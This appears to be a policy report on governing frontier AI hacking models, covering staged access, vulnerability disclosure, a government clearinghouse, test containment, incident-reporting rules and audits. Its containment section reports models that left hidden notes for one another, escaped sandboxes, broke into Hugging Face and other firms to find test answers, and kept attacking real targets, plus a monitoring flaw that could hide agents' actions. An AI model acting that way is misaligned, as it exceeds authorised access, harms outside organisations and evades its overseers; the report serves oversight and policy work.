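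CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* gives a much larger total of at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. That figure comes from a survey of partners, who may count differently, and it includes flaws whether or not they were fixed.

Staged access helps most when the model's users own the code. Business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own software. Over a longer period, Anthropic reported 530 serious flaws to open-source projects, and 75 of them were patched.

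It can also make some outsiders less safe for a while, since each patch shows attackers where a flaw was. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* reports Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. A hospital that takes a month to install updates gains little when a partner fixes a flaw quickly.

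In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Less than three months later, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its Critical level. That head start is long enough for Mozilla to fix flaws, but far too short for a power company with equipment it can switch off only once a year.

### Every user is another way in

Each partner gives outsiders more ways to reach the model, through its employees, contractors and passwords. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in. With 50 partners, the chance that at least one does so in a year is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With 200 partners, it is about 87%.

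In the known case of unauthorised use, data-labelling contractors got into Mythos Preview in spring 2026 with a key to Anthropic's own systems rather than through a partner, so stricter vetting of Glasswing members would not have stopped them. They had the model for roughly two weeks, and almost all of that time passed before Anthropic noticed. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it.

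A legal duty on access should therefore cover detection as well as vetting. Without any new research, a lab could issue separate keys for its restricted models, make each key work only on approved machines, and raise an alarm when an account meant for labelling data starts calling a hacking model.

The White House reportedly objected to widening access to Mythos Preview. The arithmetic above gives that objection some support, though a narrow programme disadvantages the water companies and hospitals left out of it. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and others for several weeks before the June expansion, and that each new member had to meet its security requirements first.

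Another approach is to give people the model's results without access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes products that run the model in the background and return only a specific item, such as a suggested patch. The customer cannot ask for an exploit. This design works well for patches and alerts but less well for scanning, because a list of flaws is useful to an attacker. Anthropic intends its scanner for code that the customer owns, but a dishonest customer could try scanning a copy of someone else's open-source program. The lab would still have to check what people scan.

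Since October 2026, Anthropic has sorted direct users into three tiers. The Defense tier covers work such as analysing malicious software. The Red Team tier adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and individuals cannot apply. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for testing systems such as power grids and flight controls. Existing Glasswing members join this tier, and Anthropic and the US government vet its members together.

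### From discovery to patch

The model produces a candidate, which may be a crash or only a suspicion that some code is unsafe. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic or the firm sends the report privately to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software, and a deadline starts to run. The deadline exists because a company that could keep a flaw secret indefinitely might never fix it. The maintainer writes and releases a fix, users install it, some very late, and Anthropic eventually publishes the details.

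Anthropic publishes a running count of its open-source findings. These are the figures for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reported directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Total reported, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 3,635 |
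| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. In an earlier count, which the Atlantic Council cited in June, they had patched 97 of 1,596, or 6%. The proportion has risen, but the backlog has also grown, because Anthropic sent more than six new reports for every additional patch between the two counts. The true number of patches may be somewhat higher, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

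Outsiders have doubted the quality of the findings too. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained in the spring that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic withheld the details. VulnCheck, a vulnerability-tracking firm, later found more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones in Anthropic's public record, and questioned the claim that over 90% of reviewed findings were real. It also cites the maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, who received five findings from Mythos: three false alarms, one harmless bug and one vulnerability.

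Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Anthropic counts a finding as real even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer would never fix it. By that standard, 94% of the reviewed findings were real. The share of reports that led to a code change would be more useful to a regulator, because a volunteer still loses an hour reading a duplicate report.

Many maintainers are unpaid, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The company found that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. The 5,087 reports come to between seven and eight per project, so a lone volunteer handling them one after another at that speed would need about 15 weeks.

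Anthropic's latest answer is to let projects opt in to receiving findings that no human has checked. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports a test in which penetration testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version of the scanner. Of these, 85 were good enough to report, 11 were genuine but duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said that Anthropic's reports, including the unchecked ones, were as good as those from people and sometimes better. But the service suits teams with time to spare, and it moves the work of checking from a well-funded company to the project.

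A lab can find a flaw cheaply while somebody else pays to repair it, much as outsiders bear costs when a lab's weights are stolen. Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security, announced in August, consists of credits for using Claude. Recipients can use the credits to draft patches, but not to pay volunteers to review them. A law could require labs that scan other people's software to contribute cash towards the repairs.

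### Shorter deadlines

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If nobody replies within 15 days, the company will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. For flaws attackers are already using, the target is seven days. Once a patch is out, Anthropic will generally wait 30 days before publishing the full technical details.

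Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* explains that the company shortened the deadline because other models will increasingly find the same bugs. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5% chance each day of independently finding a particular flaw. The chance of finding it is 36% over 90 days (1 − 0.995^90) and 14% over 30 days.

That benefit depends on the maintainer finishing in time. If there is no patch on day 30, publication reveals the flaw to every attacker, although it also lets users protect themselves by switching off the affected feature. Some evidence suggests that 30 days is realistic. The GNOME project, which makes desktop software for Linux, cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 in August because most of its maintainers who fix a bug during the private period do so in the first month (Coopersmith (2026), in *Some Changes to GNOME Security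 Tracking*, relays the announcement). But this is weak evidence about maintainers who miss both deadlines, and they are the ones whose users a shorter deadline would hurt.

Companies differ widely on deadlines for disclosing flaws. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, will move to a 60-day deadline in February 2027 and a 30-day deadline in January 2028. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) sets no deadline by default. A single legal deadline would be premature while the leading finders of flaws disagree this much, but a legislator could reasonably require each lab to publish its disclosure policy and report how often it departs from it.

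### Guarding the list of unpatched flaws

A thief who copied Anthropic's records in early November would have got about 4,500 reported flaws with no known patch, up to about 4,000 (including duplicates) that outside firms had confirmed but not yet reported, and about 28,000 candidates that no human had checked. Outside Anthropic, six security firms hold the findings they review, and projects that opt in to raw scans receive bundles of reports by email.

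Requiring labs to encrypt their findings achieves little if one employee's account can decrypt them all. A better rule would have labs encrypt each finding with its own key and give that key only to the people working on that finding. An intruder who took over a reviewer's computer would then get dozens of flaws instead of thousands. The same rule should apply to the outside firms.

Limits on retention are harder to get right. If a lab deletes its record of a flaw that it has not reported, the flaw is still in the software and someone else's model may find it. A rule could still require labs to delete a working exploit once the maintainer has confirmed the problem, because they rarely need it after that. This would not undermine the digital fingerprints that Anthropic publishes of its undisclosed findings. As Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, the fingerprinted document contains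 only a second fingerprint of the exploit, so the company could delete the exploit itself and still prove what it had reported.

A third possible duty is to report flaws to an agency. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report, within 24 hours, vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, according to the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026). The agency therefore doesn't receive every secret flaw that a manufacturer knows about. An American law that required labs to hand over all their findings would go much further and create a very large government store of flaws.

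The best argument against such a store is that the NSA lost the exploit behind WannaCry, which caused havoc in British hospitals. The Century Foundation notes that an even more prolific variant, NotPetya, followed in Ukraine a month later. A central store would also add another copy, because the lab and the maintainer would both still need theirs.

### Gold Eagle

The executive order of 2 June directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that would coordinate scanning, confirm flaws and help distribute patches. The administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency, CISA. Reports come in through VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute built for coordinating disclosure. Software then removes duplicates and ranks the rest, and engineers from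 industry and government work on the fixes. Participation is voluntary. Gold (2026) reports in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials declined to name the companies involved, though Anthropic has said it would take part.

Without a clearinghouse, five labs might scan the same popular library and send its maintainer five reports of the same bug, while nobody checks an obscure program that runs water pumps. Katie Moussouris, the researcher who reviewed Amazon's findings for Anthropic in June, said a clearinghouse that validated and merged reports "would convert AI noise into defensive signal". She also called a central collection of unpatched flaws "a juicy target", in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

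The same article quotes several experts who doubt that the government can run the programme well. Moussouris said the coordination centre behind VINCE had too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months. Alex Stamos, chief security officer of the company Corridor, saw no need for the programme because Congress had already given CISA the job of spreading warnings. The industry has also built alternatives. About 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, founded Akrites in June to give important open-source projects a shared response team.

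Officials told The Record that they were building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). Companies also worry about what they might admit by reporting flaws. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that a company may hesitate to tell the government about a flaw it can't yet fix unless it has legal protection. At its launch, the programme relied on liability protections in a 2015 information-sharing act. The law firm Wiley Rein warned in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that Congress had renewed the act only until 30 September 2026. Any law that made reporting compulsory should therefore include its own liability protection.

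A legislator could get most of the benefit without having the agency collect the details of every flaw. Each lab would send the agency its fingerprints, the number of open flaws, their severity and how long each had been open. It would send full details only if a maintainer didn't answer, or if a flaw affected so many products that no single company could coordinate the repair. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, expects people to use Gold Eagle in a similar way, for flaws that need national coordination. The agency would know which labs were holding old findings, and a spy who broke in would learn very little.

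### When an intelligence agency helps choose

The June order also gives the government a role in deciding who gets a restricted model early. Under its voluntary framework, developers can "collaborate with the Federal Government to select trusted partners" for covered frontier models. The NSA's director sets the threshold for which models are covered. The order separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate, which partly offsets a private company's tendency to start with its largest customers.

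Officials know things about likely targets that a lab doesn't, and can check whether an applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. But the NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, and it uses unpatched flaws to do it. If it relied on a flaw in a foreign company's routers, and that company got early access to a model that found the flaw, the company could patch it and shut the NSA out. The NSA would have a reason to advise against giving the company access, and could cite an ordinary security concern as the reason. There is no public evidence that it has done this, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

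American agencies have struggled with this conflict for decades. *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* recounts that before 2010 the government had no process for weighing the two interests across agencies, and that the NSA's director decided whether to keep or disclose a flaw. Agencies now decide together through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for which the NSA provides the secretariat. Officials responsible for defense and intelligence officials argue there over each newly discovered flaw.

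The government says flaws reported for repair don't enter that process. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* states that the participating agencies do not adjudicate the reports CISA collects under its disclosure policy, so they can't vote to keep one secret. Gold Eagle feeds CISA's disclosure programme, so the same rule should apply to flaws that companies report through Gold Eagle.

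This deals with the most alarming possibility but leaves two gaps. First, an agency could exploit a reported flaw during the weeks before the patch comes out, without asking to delay the patch. Second, the rule covers reports that CISA receives, but the June order lets developers give the government the model itself for up to 30 days before other partners get it. If the NSA used that time to search for flaws, any it found would be its own discoveries, and the agencies could decide to keep them secret. The order does subject early access to "use" and nondisclosure requirements, so a developer could insist on a term that forbids this.

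Congress could settle both points by barring intelligence use of any flaw that a company has reported for repair until a patch is available, and by requiring agencies to report any flaws they find while testing a developer's model. It could also have the NSA advise a civilian body about specific threats from an applicant, but leave the decision to that body, which would apply published criteria and record its reasons for each refusal. Anthropic suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent organisation with public and private members might eventually run such work. That would also take the choice of partners away from Anthropic, which has commercial reasons to prefer some over others.

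## Containing models under test and reporting breaches

Deciding who should have a hacking model requires measuring how well it hacks, but the tests can cause damage. During 2026, models being tested for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into the computers of organisations that had no part in the tests.

### Why hacking tests are hard to contain

Testers run a model without its filters, so the barrier around the test, usually called a sandbox, has to keep the model away from real systems. The sandbox is a computer system that a good enough hacker could break, so models become more able to escape as they improve at hacking. Anthropic points out that these tests select for persistence and for creative ways around obstacles, and that labs run them many thousands of times.

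A breach is unlikely in any single run, but the chance of at least one grows with the number of runs. When Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in July, it found six in which Claude had got into an outside organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a lab that does 100,000 runs should expect about four breaches.

Impossible tasks make an escape more likely. OpenAI's models were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. Its 898 tasks include 198 that no model has solved in OpenAI's internal testing. Those 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other on a channel they had improvised. Models with more tokens to reason with were also more likely to join that channel. This creates a problem for regulators, who need labs to test with large token budgets so that the results don't understate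 a model's ability.

### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

The July breach involved two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more active research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Their test computers had no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared service that supplied software packages. From May, the models used that service to leave notes for one another. In July they exploited a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet, where they searched for the answers to their test.

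They guessed that Hugging Face might have the answers. They broke in between 11 and 13 July, using flaws in its systems and login credentials that its users had accidentally made public. They ran commands on 41 of the workers that serve its datasets, gained administrator access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after their first command, they had control across several groups of machines. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used somebody's account on another service to store their tools.

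OpenAI's staff had three warnings before this happened. Around 26 May, an internal team saw a model using the notes and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports this decision. On 5 July, after the package service crashed, staff discovered that the models had taken administrator control of it. Staff rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but the models reached the internet again the next day.

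Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, but did not find evidence that its own models were responsible until 20 July, after another internal alarm. It told Hugging Face that day and informed the public the next day.

OpenAI (2026) said in a 28 July update to its first account of the breach that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype. It has since moved high-risk tests into virtual machines behind two separate network barriers. Automated monitors now read the models' reasoning and actions, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. OpenAI says these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI was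 judging its own system on a case it already understood. Alarms alone are also not enough, since people had seen earlier ones and the breach still happened.

### Open connections at an outside tester

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records two days later, and by the following day it had found three incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, the evaluator that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

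- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target. It took credentials, got into a database with several hundred rows of live data and deleted some records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package in a public software registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
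- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had tried to abandon its task and found that it couldn't.

Two of the first three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them. Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

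Anthropic first called these cases closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in its record and strengthened the evidence that its targets were real, it generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. If a legal definition of an incident depended on what the model believed, it would therefore be almost impossible to apply.

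Meta disclosed a similar case on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in an outside service. Irregular replied that this was the same problem Anthropic had already disclosed, and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox. Meta said it was investigating. Two days later, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to question Meta's containment, its ability to detect problems as they happen, and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

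Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, again during tests by Irregular. In one case it guessed passwords, and in the others it found credentials in a public repository, according to a news report that Willison (2026) quotes.

Government testers have had trouble too. On 28 July AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a test it had run 122 times. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access, and in 10 of those runs a model had acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it.

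The law firm Lowenstein warns that treating the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI incidents as one kind of failure would lead to the wrong remedy. OpenAI's models broke through a barrier, Anthropic's had none although everyone thought there was one, and AISI had deliberately left the connection open. A stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI, but Anthropic mainly needed someone to check the settings.

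### What a containment duty should require

A test network should have no route to the internet, including an indirect route through another service. The lab should also assume one of its barriers will fail. If two barriers each fail once in a thousand runs, and the failures are independent, both will fail in only one run in a million. But if both let traffic through to the same package service, a single flaw in that service defeats both.

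Some tests need internet access to be realistic. Anthropic now decides with its outside testers, case by case, whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its limits. Allowing internet access on that basis is a sensible exception if someone approves it in advance and records the reason.

Before a test starts, the lab should confirm that the barrier is in place. Anthropic asks its outside testers to verify the network settings before every evaluation, which would probably have prevented all four of its own incidents. It also asks them to have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and to confirm that each task can be solved. The lab should instruct the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that it has no access, because that may turn out to be false. The Opus 4.6 case suggests that a model also needs a way to give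 up on a task.

Live monitoring is necessary because checking a sample of records afterwards will often miss rare events. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test records. If it had sampled 10% of the 141,006 runs at random, it would have had about a 53% chance (0.9^6) of missing all six bad ones. Each of the runs in its four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of work, so a live monitor would have had plenty of time to act.

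Monitoring should cover what a model does on the network as well as what it writes. Anthropic found that its new after-the-fact monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which block an action before it happens, did catch this behaviour.

The lab also needs a tested way to stop a run. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require large developers to be able to throttle their models. But OpenAI's staff considered stopping the test on 27 June and chose not to. So a law should also require labs to decide in advance which events automatically stop a test, and to rehearse stopping one. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a good start, and the company is working on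 a system that would end a test if nobody answers the alarm.

A lab should immediately notify anyone whose systems its model has entered and give them the records they need to clean up. Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after it identified the first three incidents. Corporate disclosures usually take longer, but three days is a long wait for a company whose stolen credentials still work.

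These duties should bind the developer even when a contractor runs the test. Anthropic had spent the spring strengthening its own systems, but admits that it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. Government testers should meet the same standard, since AISI's incident shows that they can make the same kind of mistake.

Existing texts cover little of this. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to address risks from internal use, including the risk of a model circumventing oversight, but the developer decides how. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lists nine topics for a framework, and containing a model under test isn't one of them. Kelley (2026) reports in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wants to add language on containment because of the Hugging Face breach.

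### What counts as a reportable incident

Reporting rules differ more in what they count as an incident than in their reporting deadlines. Moran's other bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, predates the breach at Hugging Face. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates the bill's introduction to 25 June. The description below comes from the announcement in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

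| Rule | What counts as an incident | Who is told | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control of a model, if it causes death or injury; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| RAISE Act, New York, from January 2027 | Largely the same as in California | New office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
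| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm; serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of weights and cyberattacks | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | California's list, but without the requirement of death or injury | Under Secretary of Commerce | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe an incident occurred |
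| AI Incident Reporting Act | Theft of weights or unauthorised access to them; a model's attempts to evade oversight or resist shutdown; certain dangerous capabilities | Commerce Secretary | 7 days after discovery |

SB 53 and the July FRONTIER Act both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, that report goes to a law enforcement agency. Moran's bill would give the Commerce Department 48 hours to notify congressional leaders of the most serious incidents.

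### A theft and an escape

Suppose that both bills have become law and their reporting systems are working. On Monday 1 March 2027, a lab discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of an unreleased model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The intruder has not yet hurt anyone.

SB 53 would not require the lab to report the theft of the weights unless it resulted in death or bodily injury, so a spy who used the model quietly would not trigger the duty. RAISE uses the same definition, so its shorter reporting deadline would not apply either. New York's legislature passed a broader version in 2025, covering any theft of weights that provided clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments replaced it.

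The July FRONTIER Act would require a report by Thursday 4 March, and Moran's bill by the following Monday, if the Commerce Department had designated the model as dangerous enough. The EU Code would give the lab until Saturday 6 March. But the EU act does not cover models used only for research before they go on the market, so the lab could argue that it did not have to report the theft. It could not argue this if the thief had taken a model already on sale in Europe.

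Now suppose that on the same Monday the lab discovers that the unreleased model escaped its sandbox during an internal hacking test, broke into another company's servers and copied private files. Nobody was injured, and the damage came to a few million dollars.

California and New York would probably not receive a report of this either. Loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophic risk. The remaining clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except during "an evaluation designed to elicit" that deception. A lab could argue that a hacking test is designed to make a model circumvent controls, or that the model broke in without deceiving anyone. The exception makes sense for a test that deliberately elicits deception, since nobody needs a report each time the test works,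 but it makes much less sense once the model has entered someone else's computers.

Under the EU Code, the lab would have to report a serious cyberattack by the model within five days, but it could again say that the model was never on the market. OpenAI's breach shows why this objection matters. A prototype that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did sell, played a smaller part.

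The July FRONTIER Act is the most likely to cover the escape. It counts loss of control without requiring an injury, and its exception for evaluations applies only to deception. It doesn't define loss of control, though, and the term fits OpenAI's models, which defeated a barrier, better than Anthropic's, which used a connection that someone had left open. Moran's bill has a similar problem, since a model that uses an open connection has arguably not tried to evade oversight.

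A better definition would cover any case where a developer's model gains access to an outside system without the owner's permission. It should apply regardless of whether the model is on sale, whether a test was under way, or what the model wrote about its situation. It should also cover models below the compute threshold, which include most of the Claude models released in 2026.

Even a good definition has limited value if the deadline starts only when the lab discovers the incident. Anthropic's January incident remained unknown until August, so a 72-hour deadline would not have required a report for seven months. A lab could also delay its duty to report by not looking very hard for incidents. The reporting rule therefore depends on the duty to monitor.

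If the July bill had been in force and the discovery of 5 July had counted as a loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due on 8 July, three days before the models got into Hugging Face. An official might not have understood the report's importance in time, but having to write it might have led someone at OpenAI to connect the notes, the earlier alarm and the internet access. The leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp the significance of the notes.

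### Too many reports, or too few tests

The main objection to a wide definition is that the regulator would receive too many trivial reports. Anthropic's second search covered about 481 million records, and a first automated filter flagged 9.2 million of them as possible signs of internet access. If every such sign had to be reported, no agency could read them all. But the search ended with the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity, so a rule limited to actual break-ins would have produced four reports.

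Moran's list could create more work, because it includes capabilities as well as events. Companies would have to report a model that could help attack critical infrastructure even if no attack had occurred, and each new frontier model may now meet that description. His bill tries to limit this work by having the Commerce Department set the thresholds with advice from developers and outside experts. It would also let a company send a short first report and complete it later. Capabilities would fit better in the regular test results that a regulator needs anyway.

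Unlike breaches, near misses don't each need an urgent report, but a regulator should know how often they happen. After the July incidents, for example, Anthropic found various sandbox errors that its models had used without compromising anything outside the sandbox. The July FRONTIER Act already calls for large developers to provide a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. That summary could include near misses.

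A more serious worry is that reporting could discourage testing. The lab that runs the most hacking tests will have the most incidents to report, and a lab that tests little will look safer. Labs might also choose easier tasks or smaller budgets, which would hide what their models can do. This is a good reason to make the tests compulsory for models above a certain size, so that a lab can't improve its record by skipping them.

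Penalties also affect whether labs report breaches. American aviation has long let pilots report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it, though not for a crime or an accident. An AI law could likewise spare labs that report a breach promptly and reserve its heaviest fines for labs that conceal one or ignore an alarm. The victim of a breach should still be able to sue a lab that reported it.

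Confidentiality encourages reporting too, but the July FRONTIER Act may take it too far. Only officials who need to know could read a report, and Congress would get anonymised totals once a year, starting by January 2028. Last summer, OpenAI's public disclosure led Anthropic to find incidents dating back to April, and Meta disclosed its own case six days after Anthropic did. An annual total would not have prompted anyone to look for such incidents. The regulator should instead quickly send other labs a warning that describes the failure and names any contractor or software they might share, without necessarily identifying the lab. Irregular ran the tests in the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, so if anyone had noticed the January incident, a warning could have led all three companies to check their settings before the spring.

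## Checking that a lab complies

A reporting rule works only if the lab notices a breach and admits it. Someone outside the lab has to check its defences to find weaknesses before a thief does, and some checks are much easier to pass than others.

### From the lab's word to a simulated theft

Suppose a lab has promised that nobody can copy its best model's weights to a laptop. The easiest check is to ask the lab for a statement signed by a named executive. The signature makes a lie easier to punish, but the executive can't disclose a backup they don't know about.

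A reviewer who reads the lab's documents can compare the access policy with the list of people who have permission, and may find 400 names where the policy allows 20. But documents only describe how a system is supposed to work. A review of the paperwork for Anthropic's hacking tests would probably have confirmed that the models had no internet access, because that was written in their instructions.

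In a proper audit, outsiders test the controls directly. They choose which machines to inspect, read the logs and watch someone try to copy the model's weights. Auditors usually examine only a sample. If ten of a lab's 5,000 machines hold stray copies of the weights and the auditor examines 250, the chance of missing all ten is about 60% (0.95^10). A thief needs only one copy, so the auditor should have software search every machine and use sampling for questions that need judgement, such as whether managers really read the requests they approved.

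Resident evaluators work inside the company for months, so they can see which rules staff break when a deadline is close and whether anyone answers an alarm at night. But they may become friends with the people they are judging, and they see only what their access terms allow.

The most demanding check is a simulated attack, in which skilled testers try to steal the weights, or a harmless file of the same size. It can reveal a route that nobody at the lab had thought of. A successful theft shows that the lab is vulnerable, but the regulator learns much less from a failed attempt. By the calculation used earlier for hacking tests, three failed attempts are still consistent with a success rate of up to 71%. Hired testers also can't blackmail an engineer or spend several years on the attack, as a foreign intelligence service could.

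Hands-on testing can add a lot to a compliance check, as a small exercise at OpenAI showed. The safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher for three weeks, from 21 July to 11 August 2026. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI later told the researchers that it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Since two people found these flaws in three weeks in a system built to catch misbehaviour, a similar exercise aimed at the security of the model weights would probably find some too.

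### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term Trump now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia.

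The accord has four layers. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team checks that those controls work and that someone fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

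The accord has no legal force. Its text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), says only that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, so auditors could each examine different things. The companies did promise to meet regularly and agree on standards, but Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says this may raise antitrust concerns, because plaintiffs have already sued over the labs' alleged coordination to slow development. Having a regulator set the standards would avoid this problem.

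The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a timetable for the technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by then. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract.

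The accord also barely addresses theft. It treats cybersecurity as an ability to monitor in models, and none of its four layers covers protecting weights. The imaginary lab with copies of its model on 400 laptops could sign the accord and comply fully.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have also given outsiders longer-term access. Anthropic has given six METR staff company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI signed agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and the company statements quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describe Apollo's terms.

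| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims about whether models secretly work against their developers |
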